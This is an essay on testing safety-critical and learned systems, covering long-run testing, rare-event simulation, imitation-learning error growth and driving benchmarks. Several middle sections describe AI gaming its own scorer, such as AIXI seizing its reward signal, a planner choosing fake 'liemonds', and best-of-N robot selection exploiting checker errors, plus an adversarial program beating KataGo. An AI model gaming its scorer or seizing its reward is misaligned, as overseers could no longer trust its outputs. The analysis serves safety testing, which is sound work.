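Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, argues that critical systems are much more reliable in service than tests can demonstrate. Realistic testing can demonstrate a failure rate of perhaps one per 10,000 to 100,000 hours. If each of 100 critical systems on every airliner failed catastrophically once in 10,000 hours, the world's airliners would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents was around 40.

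Bishop argues that software faults differ from worn parts because engineers can remove them for good. Suppose a system has one dangerous fault, and each failure it causes gives engineers a 10% chance of fixing it. On average, it will cause ten failures before it is fixed. If other safeguards stop all but one in 1,000 of these failures from causing an accident, the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is 0.01.

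That figure assumes the operator grounds the fleet during each attempted repair. If the aircraft keep flying for the three months an attempt takes, the expected number of accidents roughly doubles to 0.021. Bishop calculates that this is an average of 1.3 accidents per billion hours over five years of sales. The calculation uses twice as many flying hours as the paper's formula gives, so the average should be about 2.7, still within a factor of three of the target.

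In a later mailing list post, *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, Bishop (2016) adds that this kind of argument is not sensitive to changes in the operational profile, which is useful for systems whose use is hard to predict. But the low figure is an average, and the first passengers could face a risk of up to one accident in 10 million hours. The argument also relies on engineers being able to diagnose each failure, which is harder if its cause built up over many hours.

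### Why total hours can mislead

These calculations mostly assume that the risk stays the same however long the system has been running. Butler and Finelli note that if the risk changes, the tester has to measure it separately for each stage of a run, which takes even more testing.

Suppose a fault appears only after ten hours of continuous running, and in 5% of runs that last that long. If a tester does 3,000 one-hour runs and resets the system before each one, the fault never appears. By the 3/n rule, the tester would claim at most one failure per 1,000 hours. A second tester who uses the same 3,000 hours for 100 runs of 30 hours has a 99.4% chance of finding the fault (1 − 0.95^100).

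The table shows other ways to divide 3,000 hours, assuming that the fault appears before the twelfth hour if it appears at all.

| Length of each run | Number of runs | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,000 | 0% |
| 9 hours | 333 | 0% |
| 12 hours | 250 | over 99.9% |
| 30 hours | 100 | 99.4% |
| 100 hours | 30 | 79% |
| 300 hours | 10 | 40% |

Very long runs also waste time, because each run has only one chance to reveal this fault. But a tester who doesn't know about the fault should err on the long side, because a run even one hour too short can't reveal it, and making runs three times longer than necessary hardly lowers the chance of finding it.

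Daniels and Tudor likewise argue that a million copies of a program running for an hour each give no confidence that any copy will run for two hours. They also describe a program whose counter goes up by one at every use and causes an error when it returns to zero after 65,535. The program passes 65,535 times in a row, so the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below one in 21,000, but it is certain to fail the next time.

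Ladkin objects that this example misuses the statistics, because the trials are not independent. Programmers who want independent trials reset the memory before each one. This is reasonable for a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor, if its operators also reset it after every shutdown. But if a system runs for weeks without a restart, resetting it before each one-hour trial gives sound statistics only about the first hour after a restart.

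Testers can satisfy both sides by treating a whole run, from one reset to the next, as a single trial. If 100 runs of 30 hours all finish without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such runs fail. This result remains valid even if the risk changes during a run, though it sounds weaker than "one failure per 1,000 hours".

### Choosing the length of a run

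If operators restart a system every night, each test run should last a full day of service. For systems that run too long for this, testers can use a rule based on the slowest process in the feedback loop:

minimum run length = 3T + G

T is the time constant of the slowest process, which is the time the process takes to cover about 63% of the distance to its final level. After three time constants, it has covered 95%. G is the time a small deviation then takes to grow large enough to violate the requirement.

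A heating controller might adjust a boiler every ten minutes in a building whose stone walls have a time constant of 20 hours and so need 60 hours to warm up almost fully. If the loop gain is then 1.05 and a deviation above 2% counts as a failure, a deviation of 0.1% takes 62 passes, or a little over ten hours, to grow that large. Each run should therefore last more than 70 hours. An eight-hour test would cover only 48 passes, all before the walls had warmed up.

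Some slow processes never settle. Disks fill up, parts wear and counters climb until someone resets or replaces them, so a test has to run for as long as they would go without a reset or replacement in service. If the counter in Daniels and Tudor's example went up once a second, it would return to zero after about 18 hours. Users can also be the slowest part of a feedback loop, because their habits may take months to change.

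Testers may not know every slow process in advance, so they should also plot the system's deviation over each run. If the deviation is still rising at the end, the run was too short.

When long runs take too much time to repeat often, testers can save the system's complete state at several points during a few of them and start many short tests from those saved states. They can then test the hundredth hour without waiting 100 hours each time. However, 1,000 short tests from the same five saved states reveal little about long runs that would have reached other states.

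### Steering toward rare failures

Random sampling takes many runs when failures are rare. To estimate a failure rate to within about 10%, a tester needs to see around 100 failures, which takes 10 million runs if the system fails once in 100,000. Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs by making failures more common in the test and then correcting the estimate for the change. Unlike falsification, it doesn't stop once it has found a failure.

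The simplest method is importance sampling. Suppose a strong gust occurs in one flight in 1,000, and the aircraft's controller fails in 2% of flights with such a gust. The overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or two in 100,000. A tester could simulate 1,000 flights and put a gust in half of them, which would produce about ten failures. Gusts are now 500 times too common, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The total is 10/500, or 0.02 failures, and dividing by 1,000 flights gives two in 100,000 again. With plain sampling, the tester would need to simulate about 500,000 flights to produce ten failures.

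The correction can also magnify errors. Flights without a gust are about half as common in the tests as in service, so a failure in one of them counts as two failures. A single such failure would raise the estimate a hundredfold. If the tester has chosen the wrong conditions to test more often, the estimate may stay far too low until such a failure appears, and then jump.

With splitting, the tester doesn't need to know in advance which inputs are dangerous. The tester starts many runs, keeps those that come closest to failing, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process. If one run in ten gets from each level of danger to the next, and failure is five levels above the start, the failure rate is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. With 1,000 runs per level, estimating this rate takes about 5,000 runs. Splitting works only if the measure of danger predicts failure well, because otherwise the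 tester discards runs that would have failed later.

Bridge sampling uses a series of input distributions that starts with ordinary use and gives more weight to failures at each step. The tester compares each distribution with the next where they overlap, then multiplies the results to estimate the failure rate. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) adds a neural network that reshapes neighbouring distributions so that they overlap more. The method also uses the slope of the safety score to find inputs that bring the system closer to failure.

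Sinha and colleagues tested the method on two problems whose true failure rates they had measured with 50 million plain simulations each. In one, a simulated rocket had to land within 15 metres of its target despite a random sequence of gusts. In the other, a neural network drove a car up a hill. Other researchers had proved that this network would succeed from every permitted starting position if the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a slight random starting speed, the network sometimes failed.

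The table gives the typical error of each method over ten trials, as a percentage of the true failure rate. On each problem, every method had the same limit on simulator calls, between 50,000 and 100,000.

| Method | Rocket (fails 2.3 times in 100,000) | Car (fails 1.6 times in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 105% | 49% |
| Splitting | 18% | 74% |
| Neural bridge sampling | 10% | 31% |

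Splitting worked well for the rocket but was worse than plain sampling for the car, whose failures lay in an irregular region that was hard to explore. The best estimate for the car was typically off by almost a third, which is still accurate enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in 100,000 from one in 10,000. On a simpler test problem, plain sampling was more efficient for failures more common than about one in 1,000.

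The researchers also compared two learned controllers for a racing game. Their average scores were nearly equal, at 903 and 899, but the controller with the higher average had very low scores about 2.5 times as often. A tester who compared only the averages could easily have chosen that controller.

Choosing inputs to provoke failure works only if the tester knows something about the system. *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a system could behave in any way, trying the riskiest-looking inputs first is no more efficient on average than any other order. Real systems are usually more predictable. If a landing misses by 14 metres, for example, a slightly stronger gust would probably make it miss by 15.

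Some related methods find failures efficiently without estimating how common they are. Parashar, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based Bayesian Inference for Testing of Autonomous Systems*, found up to twice as many failures as a random-walk search, using half as many samples. Their results help engineers see what can go wrong, but dividing the number of failures by the number of samples doesn't give a failure rate.

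### When the sample doesn't match service

A system can make its own usage profile out of date by changing how people use it. Suppose that before the cruise control went on sale, drivers spent 1% of their time towing a trailer down long hills. A test of 3,000 hours without a failure then includes about 30 such hours, enough to show only that the failure rate in those conditions is below about 10% per hour. If drivers find that the system makes towing downhill easier and start using it for that 20% of its running time, the overall failure rate could be as high as 2% per hour, which is 20 times the limit the tester originally calculated.

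A cautious manufacturer would therefore release the system to a small group of drivers, record a new profile once their habits have settled, and test again. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket accident as evidence that even a small change in profile, in that case from that of the earlier Ariane 4, can be catastrophic.

The trials may also be less independent than they look. Thirty cars driven for 100 hours each give 3,000 hours of driving. But if failures depend on something that varies between cars and not over time, such as how a mechanic aligned each car's radar, the tester has only 30 independent trials. If none of the 30 cars fails, up to about 10% of all cars could still have the fault.

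More runs can't correct a simulator that leaves out a feedback loop. Bell's computer model of the 525 omitted the path from the vibrating seat through the pilot's arm, so a million trouble-free flights in that model would have given no evidence about the failure that destroyed the helicopter. Testers can look for missing loops by giving the real system and the simulation the same small push. If the deviation dies away more slowly in the real system, the simulation may lack a feedback path that reinforces it.

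Testers can also hide failures by ending runs early. Suppose safety drivers take over from the cruise control 12 times in 3,000 hours because the car is behaving oddly, and no collision occurs. If the tester counts no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is one per 1,000 hours. If all 12 would have ended in a collision, the limit is about 6.5 per 1,000 hours. To find out which count is closer to the truth, the tester can recreate the moment before each takeover in a simulation and let the run continue without the driver.

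## Deciding whether safety on typical inputs is enough

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, would pass almost any test against typical opponents. But *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) describes a program that researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, trained solely to beat KataGo. It won 97% of their games, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A player who just wants a practice partner can ignore this weakness, but it matters to anyone who bets money on KataGo against all opponents.

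Some AI safety researchers think powerful AI systems must be adversarially robust, which means safe even on inputs chosen to make them fail. Others think the systems need to be safe only on the inputs they will actually receive. Adversarial robustness is much harder to achieve. In 2023, FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

### Why a system might find its own worst inputs

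In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky (2017) compares building a bridge with designing a cipher. Most bridges that competent engineers design in good faith stay up, but a cipher has to survive every attack its opponents can think of, and surviving all the attacks so far doesn't prove it will survive the next. Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI is more like the cipher, even if nobody attacks it, because the AI itself searches hard for whatever scores best by its own criterion.

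One of Yudkowsky's examples is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the agent's creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent. Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal. It would then be working as designed, since the design specifies maximising the signal.

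*Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* is a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The person who started it accepted that a public chatbot must withstand users who try to break it, but asked why a system without such users should need the same protection.

A commenter called DaemonicSigil answered that the agent's own planner would supply the pressure. Suppose one part of an agent scores outcomes, and another part searches for the plan with the highest score. If the scorer badly overrates a few plans, the search will tend to pick them. In DaemonicSigil's example, an AI is supposed to make diamonds, but its scorer also gives full marks to "liemonds", fakes that cost far less to make. A planner that compares the two will choose liemonds.

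FAR.AI applies the same argument to methods for making AI safe. Many of these methods use a helper system to grade or inspect the main one. If the main system's training rewards high grades, it also rewards any output that the helper wrongly grades highly. FAR.AI rates this risk as high for systems that learn from a model of human approval, and as low to medium for systems that imitate human examples, because imitation gives them little incentive to exploit the helper's mistakes.

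More computing power might not solve the problem. A later version of FAR.AI's opponent won 76% of its games against KataGo even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, although about 2,000 are enough to make it strongly superhuman. FAR.AI's subjective guess was a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterward, and a 35% chance that they never would. By "solved", it meant only that nobody could exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe.

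### Why a sound system might not look for them

Another commenter, cfoster0, replied that an agent uses its planner to get what it wants, which is not a high score. An agent that has learned to value diamonds will ask how diamonds form or where jewellers buy them, and the answers will lead it to diamonds. Liemonds come from a different process, which the agent would look for only if it set out to get the highest possible score from its own scorer, and nothing in its training taught it to do that.

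Most people can probably be talked into something terrible by the right sequence of arguments, but they seem to live safely because they don't go looking for it. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope similarly compares training an AI to raising a child, which parents manage without thinking like computer security experts. FAR.AI draws the opposite lesson from people, noting that some cult members have lost their possessions, freedom and even their lives.

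In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI has to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it is "in fact exposed to". Recognising cats in new photographs, for example, is easier than producing the most cat-like image possible. A slightly wrong idea of a cat is good enough for the photographs, because few of them are cases where the idea is wrong, but searching for the most cat-like image may lead straight to such cases.

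Carlsmith hopes that an AI's rules against harmful actions can work like the first task. Honest people rule out lies and then choose what to say for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest possible statement. But Carlsmith worries that an AI with a long-term goal could find a harmful plan that its rules fail to exclude. He thinks relying on such rules in smarter-than-human systems would be extremely dangerous.

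### What the disagreement turns on

The two commenters agreed that an agent is optimising its scorer's score if it runs a search and takes the action with the highest score. They disagreed about whether future agents would work like this. A tester doesn't have to settle that, because they can find out how a particular system chooses. Many current systems generate several answers or plans and keep the one with the highest score, so DaemonicSigil's argument applies to them directly.

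The share of harmful plans matters much less when something is searching for them. If 1% of possible plans are harmful, a system that picks a plan at random is safe 99% of the time. A thorough search for a harmful plan will find one even if the share is far smaller.

People also assume the worst when there is no opponent, because a method that works in the worst case also works in easier conditions. Cryptographers, for example, assume that someone reads every message, though usually nobody does. This standard is often too strict for learned systems. No learning method can predict well in every conceivable world, so a tester who requires this will reject every system. A more practical approach is to assume the worst about one part of the system's surroundings, such as the text of incoming emails, and measure how the rest usually behaves.

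### How selection magnifies a rare error

Suppose a scorer badly overrates one candidate in 10,000, and an overrated candidate always gets a higher score than a sound one. If a system compares N independent candidates and picks the highest score, the chance that it picks an overrated one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N

| Candidates compared | Chance that the winner is overrated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
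| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

The scorer is equally accurate in every row. An agent that compares 1,000 candidates for each of 100 daily decisions scores 100,000 candidates a day, so it will almost certainly act on an overrated one within a day.

Checking the scorer on random candidates is therefore an inefficient test. If a tester checks 3,000 candidates and finds no bad errors, the 3/n rule from the previous section implies that the scorer overrates at most about one in 1,000. At that rate, the best of 1,000 candidates could still be overrated 63% of the time. To bring this below 1%, the tester would have to check about 300,000 random candidates. Alternatively, the tester could repeat the whole selection 300 times and check only the winners. If none were overrated, that would support the same 1% limit.

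In practice, the scorer's errors don't always decide which candidate wins. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the outcome depends on those errors. If they are independent of true quality and follow a bell curve, comparing more candidates never makes the expected result worse. If large errors are somewhat more common than under a bell curve, the result can improve and then level off. The result eventually falls back to the quality of a random pick only if extreme errors are far more common, and even then it may improve at first.

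They also prove that a flaw that affects only a small fraction of scores, at the very top, has little effect until the number of candidates approaches one divided by that fraction. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time, so a scorer's average accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its winners. Gui and colleagues examined real answers to questions from five tasks and found that such failures were rare and all involved writing computer code. However, they had 32 answers per question and warn against assuming that an improvement will continue beyond the number tested.

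### An experiment with simulated robots

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how selecting among proposed movements affects a robot's safety. The robot's control model receives camera images and a written instruction, then proposes several short sequences of movements. A checking program simulates each sequence and scores it for safety and progress. The robot starts to carry out the highest-scoring sequence, then repeats the process.

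The researchers put errors only into the checking program. In one version, its object positions were wrong, typically by about 10 cm in each direction. In two others, its predicted response of the robot's arm was too weak or too strong. They then used an accurate simulator to test whether each chosen action was really safe.

To isolate the checker's mistakes about position, they discarded every action that it predicted would be unsafe and chose the remaining one with the most progress. On the same saved decisions, this rule chose an unsafe action 95 times with 5 candidates per decision and 161 times with 75. A stricter safety filter based on the same checker could not have removed these actions, because the checker rated them as completely safe.

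Part of this increase may come from the researchers leaving out decisions where no candidate looked safe, which can only become rarer as the number of candidates rises from 5 to 75. The increase was much smaller than in the worked example, where the same change would multiply the risk by almost 15. One likely reason is that the checker's errors were common and moderate, while those in the example are rare and always determine which candidate wins.

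Across all 60 tasks, comparing more candidates still helped slightly. The robot broke a safety rule in 10.3% of runs with one candidate and 9.1% with 75. With an accurate checker, 75 candidates reduced this to 4.5%, so the checker's errors removed most of the benefit. Some tasks got worse. In one group, violations rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75, but these are only 5 and 9 runs out of 50, and the researchers had picked the group because it showed this increase.

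Choosing randomly among the high-scoring candidates, weighted toward higher scores, reduced violations under all three kinds of error. When the checker underestimated the arm's strength, violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2%. No single setting worked best for every kind of error, so an engineer would need some idea of which errors the checker makes to choose one.

### Three sources of bad inputs

An attacker and an internal search both select inputs that cause failure. Feedback can also produce harmful inputs through accumulation, when ordinary outputs gradually change the state until an ordinary input does harm. In the Bell 525 accident, a combination of airspeed and rotor speed shook the helicopter apart, though nobody was searching for one that would.

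Much of the dispute leaves out how failures accumulate. The person who started the LessWrong discussion listed several possible sources of pressure on a system's safety, including hidden optimisers inside it, its training process and competition between agents, all of which involve selection. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Ed Felten on how harmless failures can add up to "a dangerous tower of trouble", but in Felten's account a clever adversary piles them up. FAR.AI comes closer to addressing accumulation when it discusses a system that answers hard questions by putting smaller ones to copies of itself, where one bad answer could spread through all the rest.

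One of cfoster0's arguments relies on feedback. An agent that finds mostly diamonds gets better at finding diamonds, so it meets fewer liemonds later. But whether liemonds keep getting rarer depends on the loop gain. Suppose an agent starts with one liemond per 100 diamonds, and each round of learning multiplies that ratio by 0.9. After 49 rounds, there is about one liemond per 17,000 diamonds. If each round multiplies the ratio by 1.1 instead, liemonds outnumber diamonds after 49 rounds.

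The second case can arise even if the agent doesn't search for high scores. If it can't tell liemonds from diamonds and liemonds are easier to get, every batch it finds may teach it to return to the same source. cfoster0 thinks an agent wouldn't make liemonds by accident, which would keep the ratio at zero. That is plausible for an elaborate fake, but less so for everyday errors, such as a wrong figure that an agent copies from one report into the next.

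Accumulation also complicates Carlsmith's standard. The inputs a system is actually exposed to depend partly on its own earlier outputs, so a tester can't list them by recording the inputs to another system. The tester has to run the system being tested, with its feedback loop closed, for as long as its state can keep changing.

Testers can find out which source is responsible for a failure by removing one at a time.

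| Source | What selects the harmful input | How to remove it for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker | A person or program that wants a failure | Use only trusted messages and files |
| A search inside the system | The step that keeps the highest score | Use the first candidate instead of the best one |
| Accumulation through feedback | Nothing | Reset the state before each input |

Suppose an agent causes harm in 40 of 1,000 test runs. If using the first candidate lowers this to 36 and resetting the state lowers it to 4, most of the harm comes from accumulation, and a better scorer would probably not help much. Sources of harm can also combine, as when an attacker plants a small error that a feedback loop then amplifies. Removing either source may then prevent the failure, so the tester should also try removing both together.

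### Choosing a guarantee

An AI agent that pays a company's suppliers might read invoices from outside the company, compare several possible actions for each, and keep notes on every supplier.

The tester should ask who or what selects the inputs. Anyone can send the company an invoice, and a fraudster can keep changing one until it works. The share of invoices that are fraudulent will rise as soon as one succeeds, so the share in past records is a poor guide. For the text of invoices, the tester needs a worst-case search like those described earlier. For the agent's choice among actions, the tester should check the actions that win when the agent chooses from the full number of candidates. Random samples are enough for inputs that nobody selects, such as the date an honest supplier sends a bill.

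The more inputs a system handles, the lower its failure rate must be. If the agent makes one serious mistake per million invoices, a company that processes 100 invoices a day will run for about 27 years, on average, before the first one. A payment service that processes 10 million a day will average ten serious mistakes a day.

A failure rate per invoice is misleading when the agent carries state from one invoice to the next. If the agent writes a wrong account number in its notes, every later payment to that supplier may go astray. The tester should measure failures per run, from one reset of the notes to the next, as described in the previous section. If the company never clears the notes, testing each invoice separately can't show how the agent will behave in its tenth month.

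The last question is whether the harm can be undone. If the bank can recall a payment within a day and someone checks the payments every evening, the company can tolerate occasional mistakes. If it can't recover the money, what matters is the chance of at least one serious mistake during the agent's lifetime. If the agent makes an average of one serious mistake per million invoices, that chance is 63% over a million invoices.

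For harm that can't be undone, a low average failure rate is often not enough, but a worst-case guarantee for a learned system may be impossible to get. The company can instead limit what the agent is able to do, which Carlsmith calls option control. For example, a few lines of ordinary software can block any payment above £500 that a person hasn't approved. This limit applies whatever invoice the agent receives, and an engineer can verify the code completely. The software should also cap the daily total, because 200 payments of £499 would add up to almost £100,000.

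## Testing learned components whose actions change their inputs

A learned controller's actions change its later inputs, so it can leave the conditions its training covered even if the world around it stays the same. Suppose engineers train a neural network to steer a car by having it copy recordings of a good driver, a method called imitation learning. Nearly all the recordings show the car close to the middle of its lane. On the road, the network steers slightly wrong and the car drifts 30 cm to the left. Few recordings show a car in that position, so the network's next command is less accurate, and the car drifts further, into positions that even fewer recordings show.

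Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a learned system's training or tests and those it meets in use. Snow can cause it for a driving network, but engineers can prepare for snow by recording other cars in it. The network's own errors can also cause it, by leading the car into states that recordings of other drivers may not contain.

### How one mistake can become a hundred

In 2010, the robotics researchers Ross and Bagnell worked out how far such errors can add up. Suppose a network makes the wrong choice on one step in 10,000, measured on states from the expert's own runs, and each run lasts 1,000 steps. If the system recovers from every mistake before the next step, the expected number of mistakes per run is

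εT = 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1

where ε is the error rate and T is the number of steps.

Now suppose the first mistake takes the system into states that the expert never visited, where every later choice is wrong too. About 10% of runs contain a first mistake, and on average it comes near the middle of the run, so the expected number of mistakes is about 48. The number can be higher because ε is only an average over the run. If all the errors fell on the first step, the network would get that step wrong in 10% of runs, and each of those runs would contain 1,000 mistakes. The upper bound is therefore

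εT² = 0.0001 × 1,000² = 100

A test on the expert's states measures only ε, which is the same in both cases. The thousandfold difference arises because the system recovers in only one of them.

### When every action is slightly wrong

This calculation treats each action as either right or wrong, which suits a choice between chess moves. A steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly, so the result depends on how quickly small differences grow. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these differences can grow exponentially. In the problems the paper constructs, the ratio of the imitator's error in use to its error on the expert's states grows at least as fast as 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps, until the error reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 131.

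Copying the expert can go wrong even though these systems are stable, both when left alone and under the expert's control. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each step multiplies a deviation by either 1.05 or −1.05, and it is impossible to tell which from the demonstrations because they never contain a deviation. A controller that subtracts 1.05 times the deviation removes it completely if the multiplier is 1.05, but makes it 2.1 times as large if the multiplier is −1.05. Whatever fixed proportion the controller uses, the deviation keeps growing in at least one case.

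In this example the deviation also grows without a controller. The proof instead uses pairs of systems in which doing nothing is safe. But a controller that does nothing fails to imitate the expert, and any smooth controller that closely matches the demonstrations makes one system in the pair unstable.

The proof depends on several conditions:

- The learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions, and can neither practise on it nor ask the expert for more demonstrations.
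- The learned controller looks only at the current state, and its average response changes smoothly with that state.
- Any randomness in the controller is the same in every state.
- The demonstrations leave some kinds of deviation unexplored.

The result also applies to the hardest problems in a family, so growth will be slower in many real systems. But if the system can be unstable without control and has enough state variables, the growth can be as fast as 2^H for any kind of controller, which is a factor of about 1,000 in ten steps.

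If the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, the error grows at most linearly with the length of the run. Another remedy is for the controller to choose several actions at once and carry them out before measuring the state again. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, sequences of four or eight actions performed much better than single actions, probably because the system was stable on its own and deviations could shrink between measurements.

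The same simulation shows that choosing between versions of a controller by their error on held-out demonstrations can favor a worse one. As an ordinary imitator was trained, that error fell while its closed-loop error rose. Random commands eventually did better than every learned controller.

### Whether open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving

Researchers have run both open-loop and closed-loop tests on many learned driving models that turn camera images into a planned path for the next few seconds. An open-loop benchmark scores the plan for a single recorded moment. A closed-loop simulator moves the car along the plan and generates the next camera images from its new position.

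*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results on the two kinds of test. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. A perfect predictor would score −1 for distance from the human's path, because a lower distance is better.

| Open-loop measure | Models | Correlation with closed-loop score |
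|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human driver's path | 7 | −0.36 |
| Avoiding collisions | 8 | 0.45 |
| Time left before a possible collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 8 | 0.71 |
| Progress along the route | 8 | 0.83 |
| NAVSIM score, which combines the last four with comfort | 8 | 0.90 |

The traditional measure, distance from the human driver's path, correlates too weakly with closed-loop driving performance to distinguish the relationship from chance. The combined score from NAVSIM, a widely used open-loop benchmark, correlates far better. But the comparison covers only eight models, and most of the closed-loop results come from single runs, even though repeated runs of one model can differ by about five points out of 100.

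Open-loop tests can also misrank individual models even when the overall correlation is high. SafeDrive ranked third of the eight in open loop and fifth in closed loop. It was the best at avoiding collisions, but the closed-loop test also penalises driving too slowly. Wang and colleagues suggest that small delays can add up. A slightly slow model loses about 2% of its progress score over four seconds, but on a whole route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. The two kinds of test also agreed only partly in *DriveE2E* (2025), where the model with the largest open-loop error drove worst in closed loop but two better models swapped places.

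Open-loop scores may work better for comparing versions of one model. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as a single design received more data and computing power. But training a model to raise its open-loop score can make its closed-loop performance worse. In Zhu, Qu and colleagues' *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), such training raised a planner's score from 0.698 to 0.809, but its closed-loop success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%.

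The cause was a small error in speed. The car follows only the first half second or so of each plan before the model makes a new one. After the training, that first part was typically 0.70 metres per second faster than the car's current speed, compared with 0.18 before. Such an error barely affects the open-loop score, which changed by less than 0.001 when the researchers made the start of recorded human drives 1 metre per second faster. But in closed loop, the car repeats the error with every new plan. If nothing corrected it, seven plans would add almost 5 metres per second in under four seconds.

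Zhu and colleagues tested only 90 four-second events and chose half of them because the original planner had failed on them in open loop, so their percentages don't describe ordinary driving. When they repeated the experiment on NAVSIM data, the same kind of training raised the open-loop score from 0.832 to 0.880 and the closed-loop success rate from 53.9% to 89.6%. A rising open-loop score therefore neither indicates nor rules out problems in closed loop.

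The gap has other causes besides accumulating error. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop measures often penalise a valid plan because the human driver chose a different one. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points out that a plan can also score well even if the car's controller would have difficulty following it.

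### Why the models fail to turn

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested one basic skill, turning at a junction. On NAVSIM, four leading models' plans for turns succeeded 86% to 95% of the time. When six models drove 269 turns in three closed-loop simulators, they passed only 36% on average, although the closed-loop rule for passing was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100% of the time. The models failed most often because the car left the road or hit something beside it. Collisions with other vehicles caused only about a tenth of the failures.

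The researchers also measured one model's distribution shift. When they placed the car at the human's recorded positions inside a junction, the model's plan strayed more than half a metre from the human's path on 2% to 3% of frames. When the model drove the car itself, the figure rose to 12%.

In one simulator, the models drove each turn from eight starts that differed slightly in position, heading and speed. Most models passed some turns from one start and failed them from another. The starting errors largely disappeared on the approach, and the passing and failing runs diverged only inside the junction. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry, in the more harmful direction, made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Moving it sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs.

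They then took failed turns and rotated each new plan by the car's current heading error, typically less than 2 degrees. This fixed about half of the turns, while rotations of the same size in random directions fixed almost none. The models could plan the turn from a human's position, but they corrected their own small heading errors too little.

### Neural networks in the control loop

*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of error that arise when a neural network helps control a machine.

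The identification error arises while engineers collect the training data. An unstable machine needs a working controller during this stage, and that controller reacts to disturbances that nobody measures. Suppose a drone leans into every gust and therefore stays still. The recordings contain a lot of leaning and no movement, so a network may learn that leaning has no effect. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem by allowing only models that the controller used during data collection would stabilise, since that controller kept the real machine steady.

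The action error arises when engineers deploy the trained network. Its commands move the machine into states that were rare or absent in the training data, where the network performs worse. The tracking error applies if the network keeps learning in service. Its best settings depend on the machine's state, which keeps changing, so its actual settings always lag behind them.

Lippi's sensitivity analysis describes how a fixed error in the network's parameters affects the machine over time:

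S(next) = Φ × S + Λ

S is how much the machine's state has changed for a small change in the parameters. Λ is the change that the network's commands add at each step, and Φ is the share of the existing change that remains after one step. If Φ is constant and below 1, S levels off at Λ/(1 − Φ). This limit is 2 times the effect of a single step when Φ is 0.5, 10 times when Φ is 0.9, and 100 times when Φ is 0.99. A loop that is only just stable can therefore turn a barely measurable error in the network into a large permanent offset. The analysis holds only near the states where Φ was measured.

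The experiment simulates a single joint, as in a powered exoskeleton, that moves according to

x(next) = 1.05x + 0.15x³ + u + w

where x is the joint's angle in radians, u is the control command and w is random noise. A conventional controller first made the joint follow a small wave of ±0.3 radians, and the network learned from 150 recorded steps. At 0.3 radians, the x³ term contributes only 0.004, so the data hardly reveal it. At 1 radian, it contributes 0.15. With the conventional controller alone, small deviations stop dying away at about 1.1 radians.

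Lippi then made the joint follow a much larger wave while the conventional controller kept running and the network added its own commands. With the network's parameters fixed, the joint went out of control in 64 of 100 trials. The table gives the average squared distance from the intended movement in the other 36.

| Controller | Error in the 36 stable trials |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
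| With a fixed network | 0.122 |
| With a network that keeps learning | 0.004 |
| The same, but learning too slowly | 0.710 |
| The same, but learning too fast and without a limit on each update | 19.3 |

These averages leave out the 64 trials in which the fixed network failed, so a tester who looked only at them would conclude that the network improved on the conventional controller. Continued learning worked very well at one speed and badly at two others, so engineers who add it have another feedback loop to test. A conventional adaptive controller without a neural network did almost as well as the best version, with an error of 0.006.

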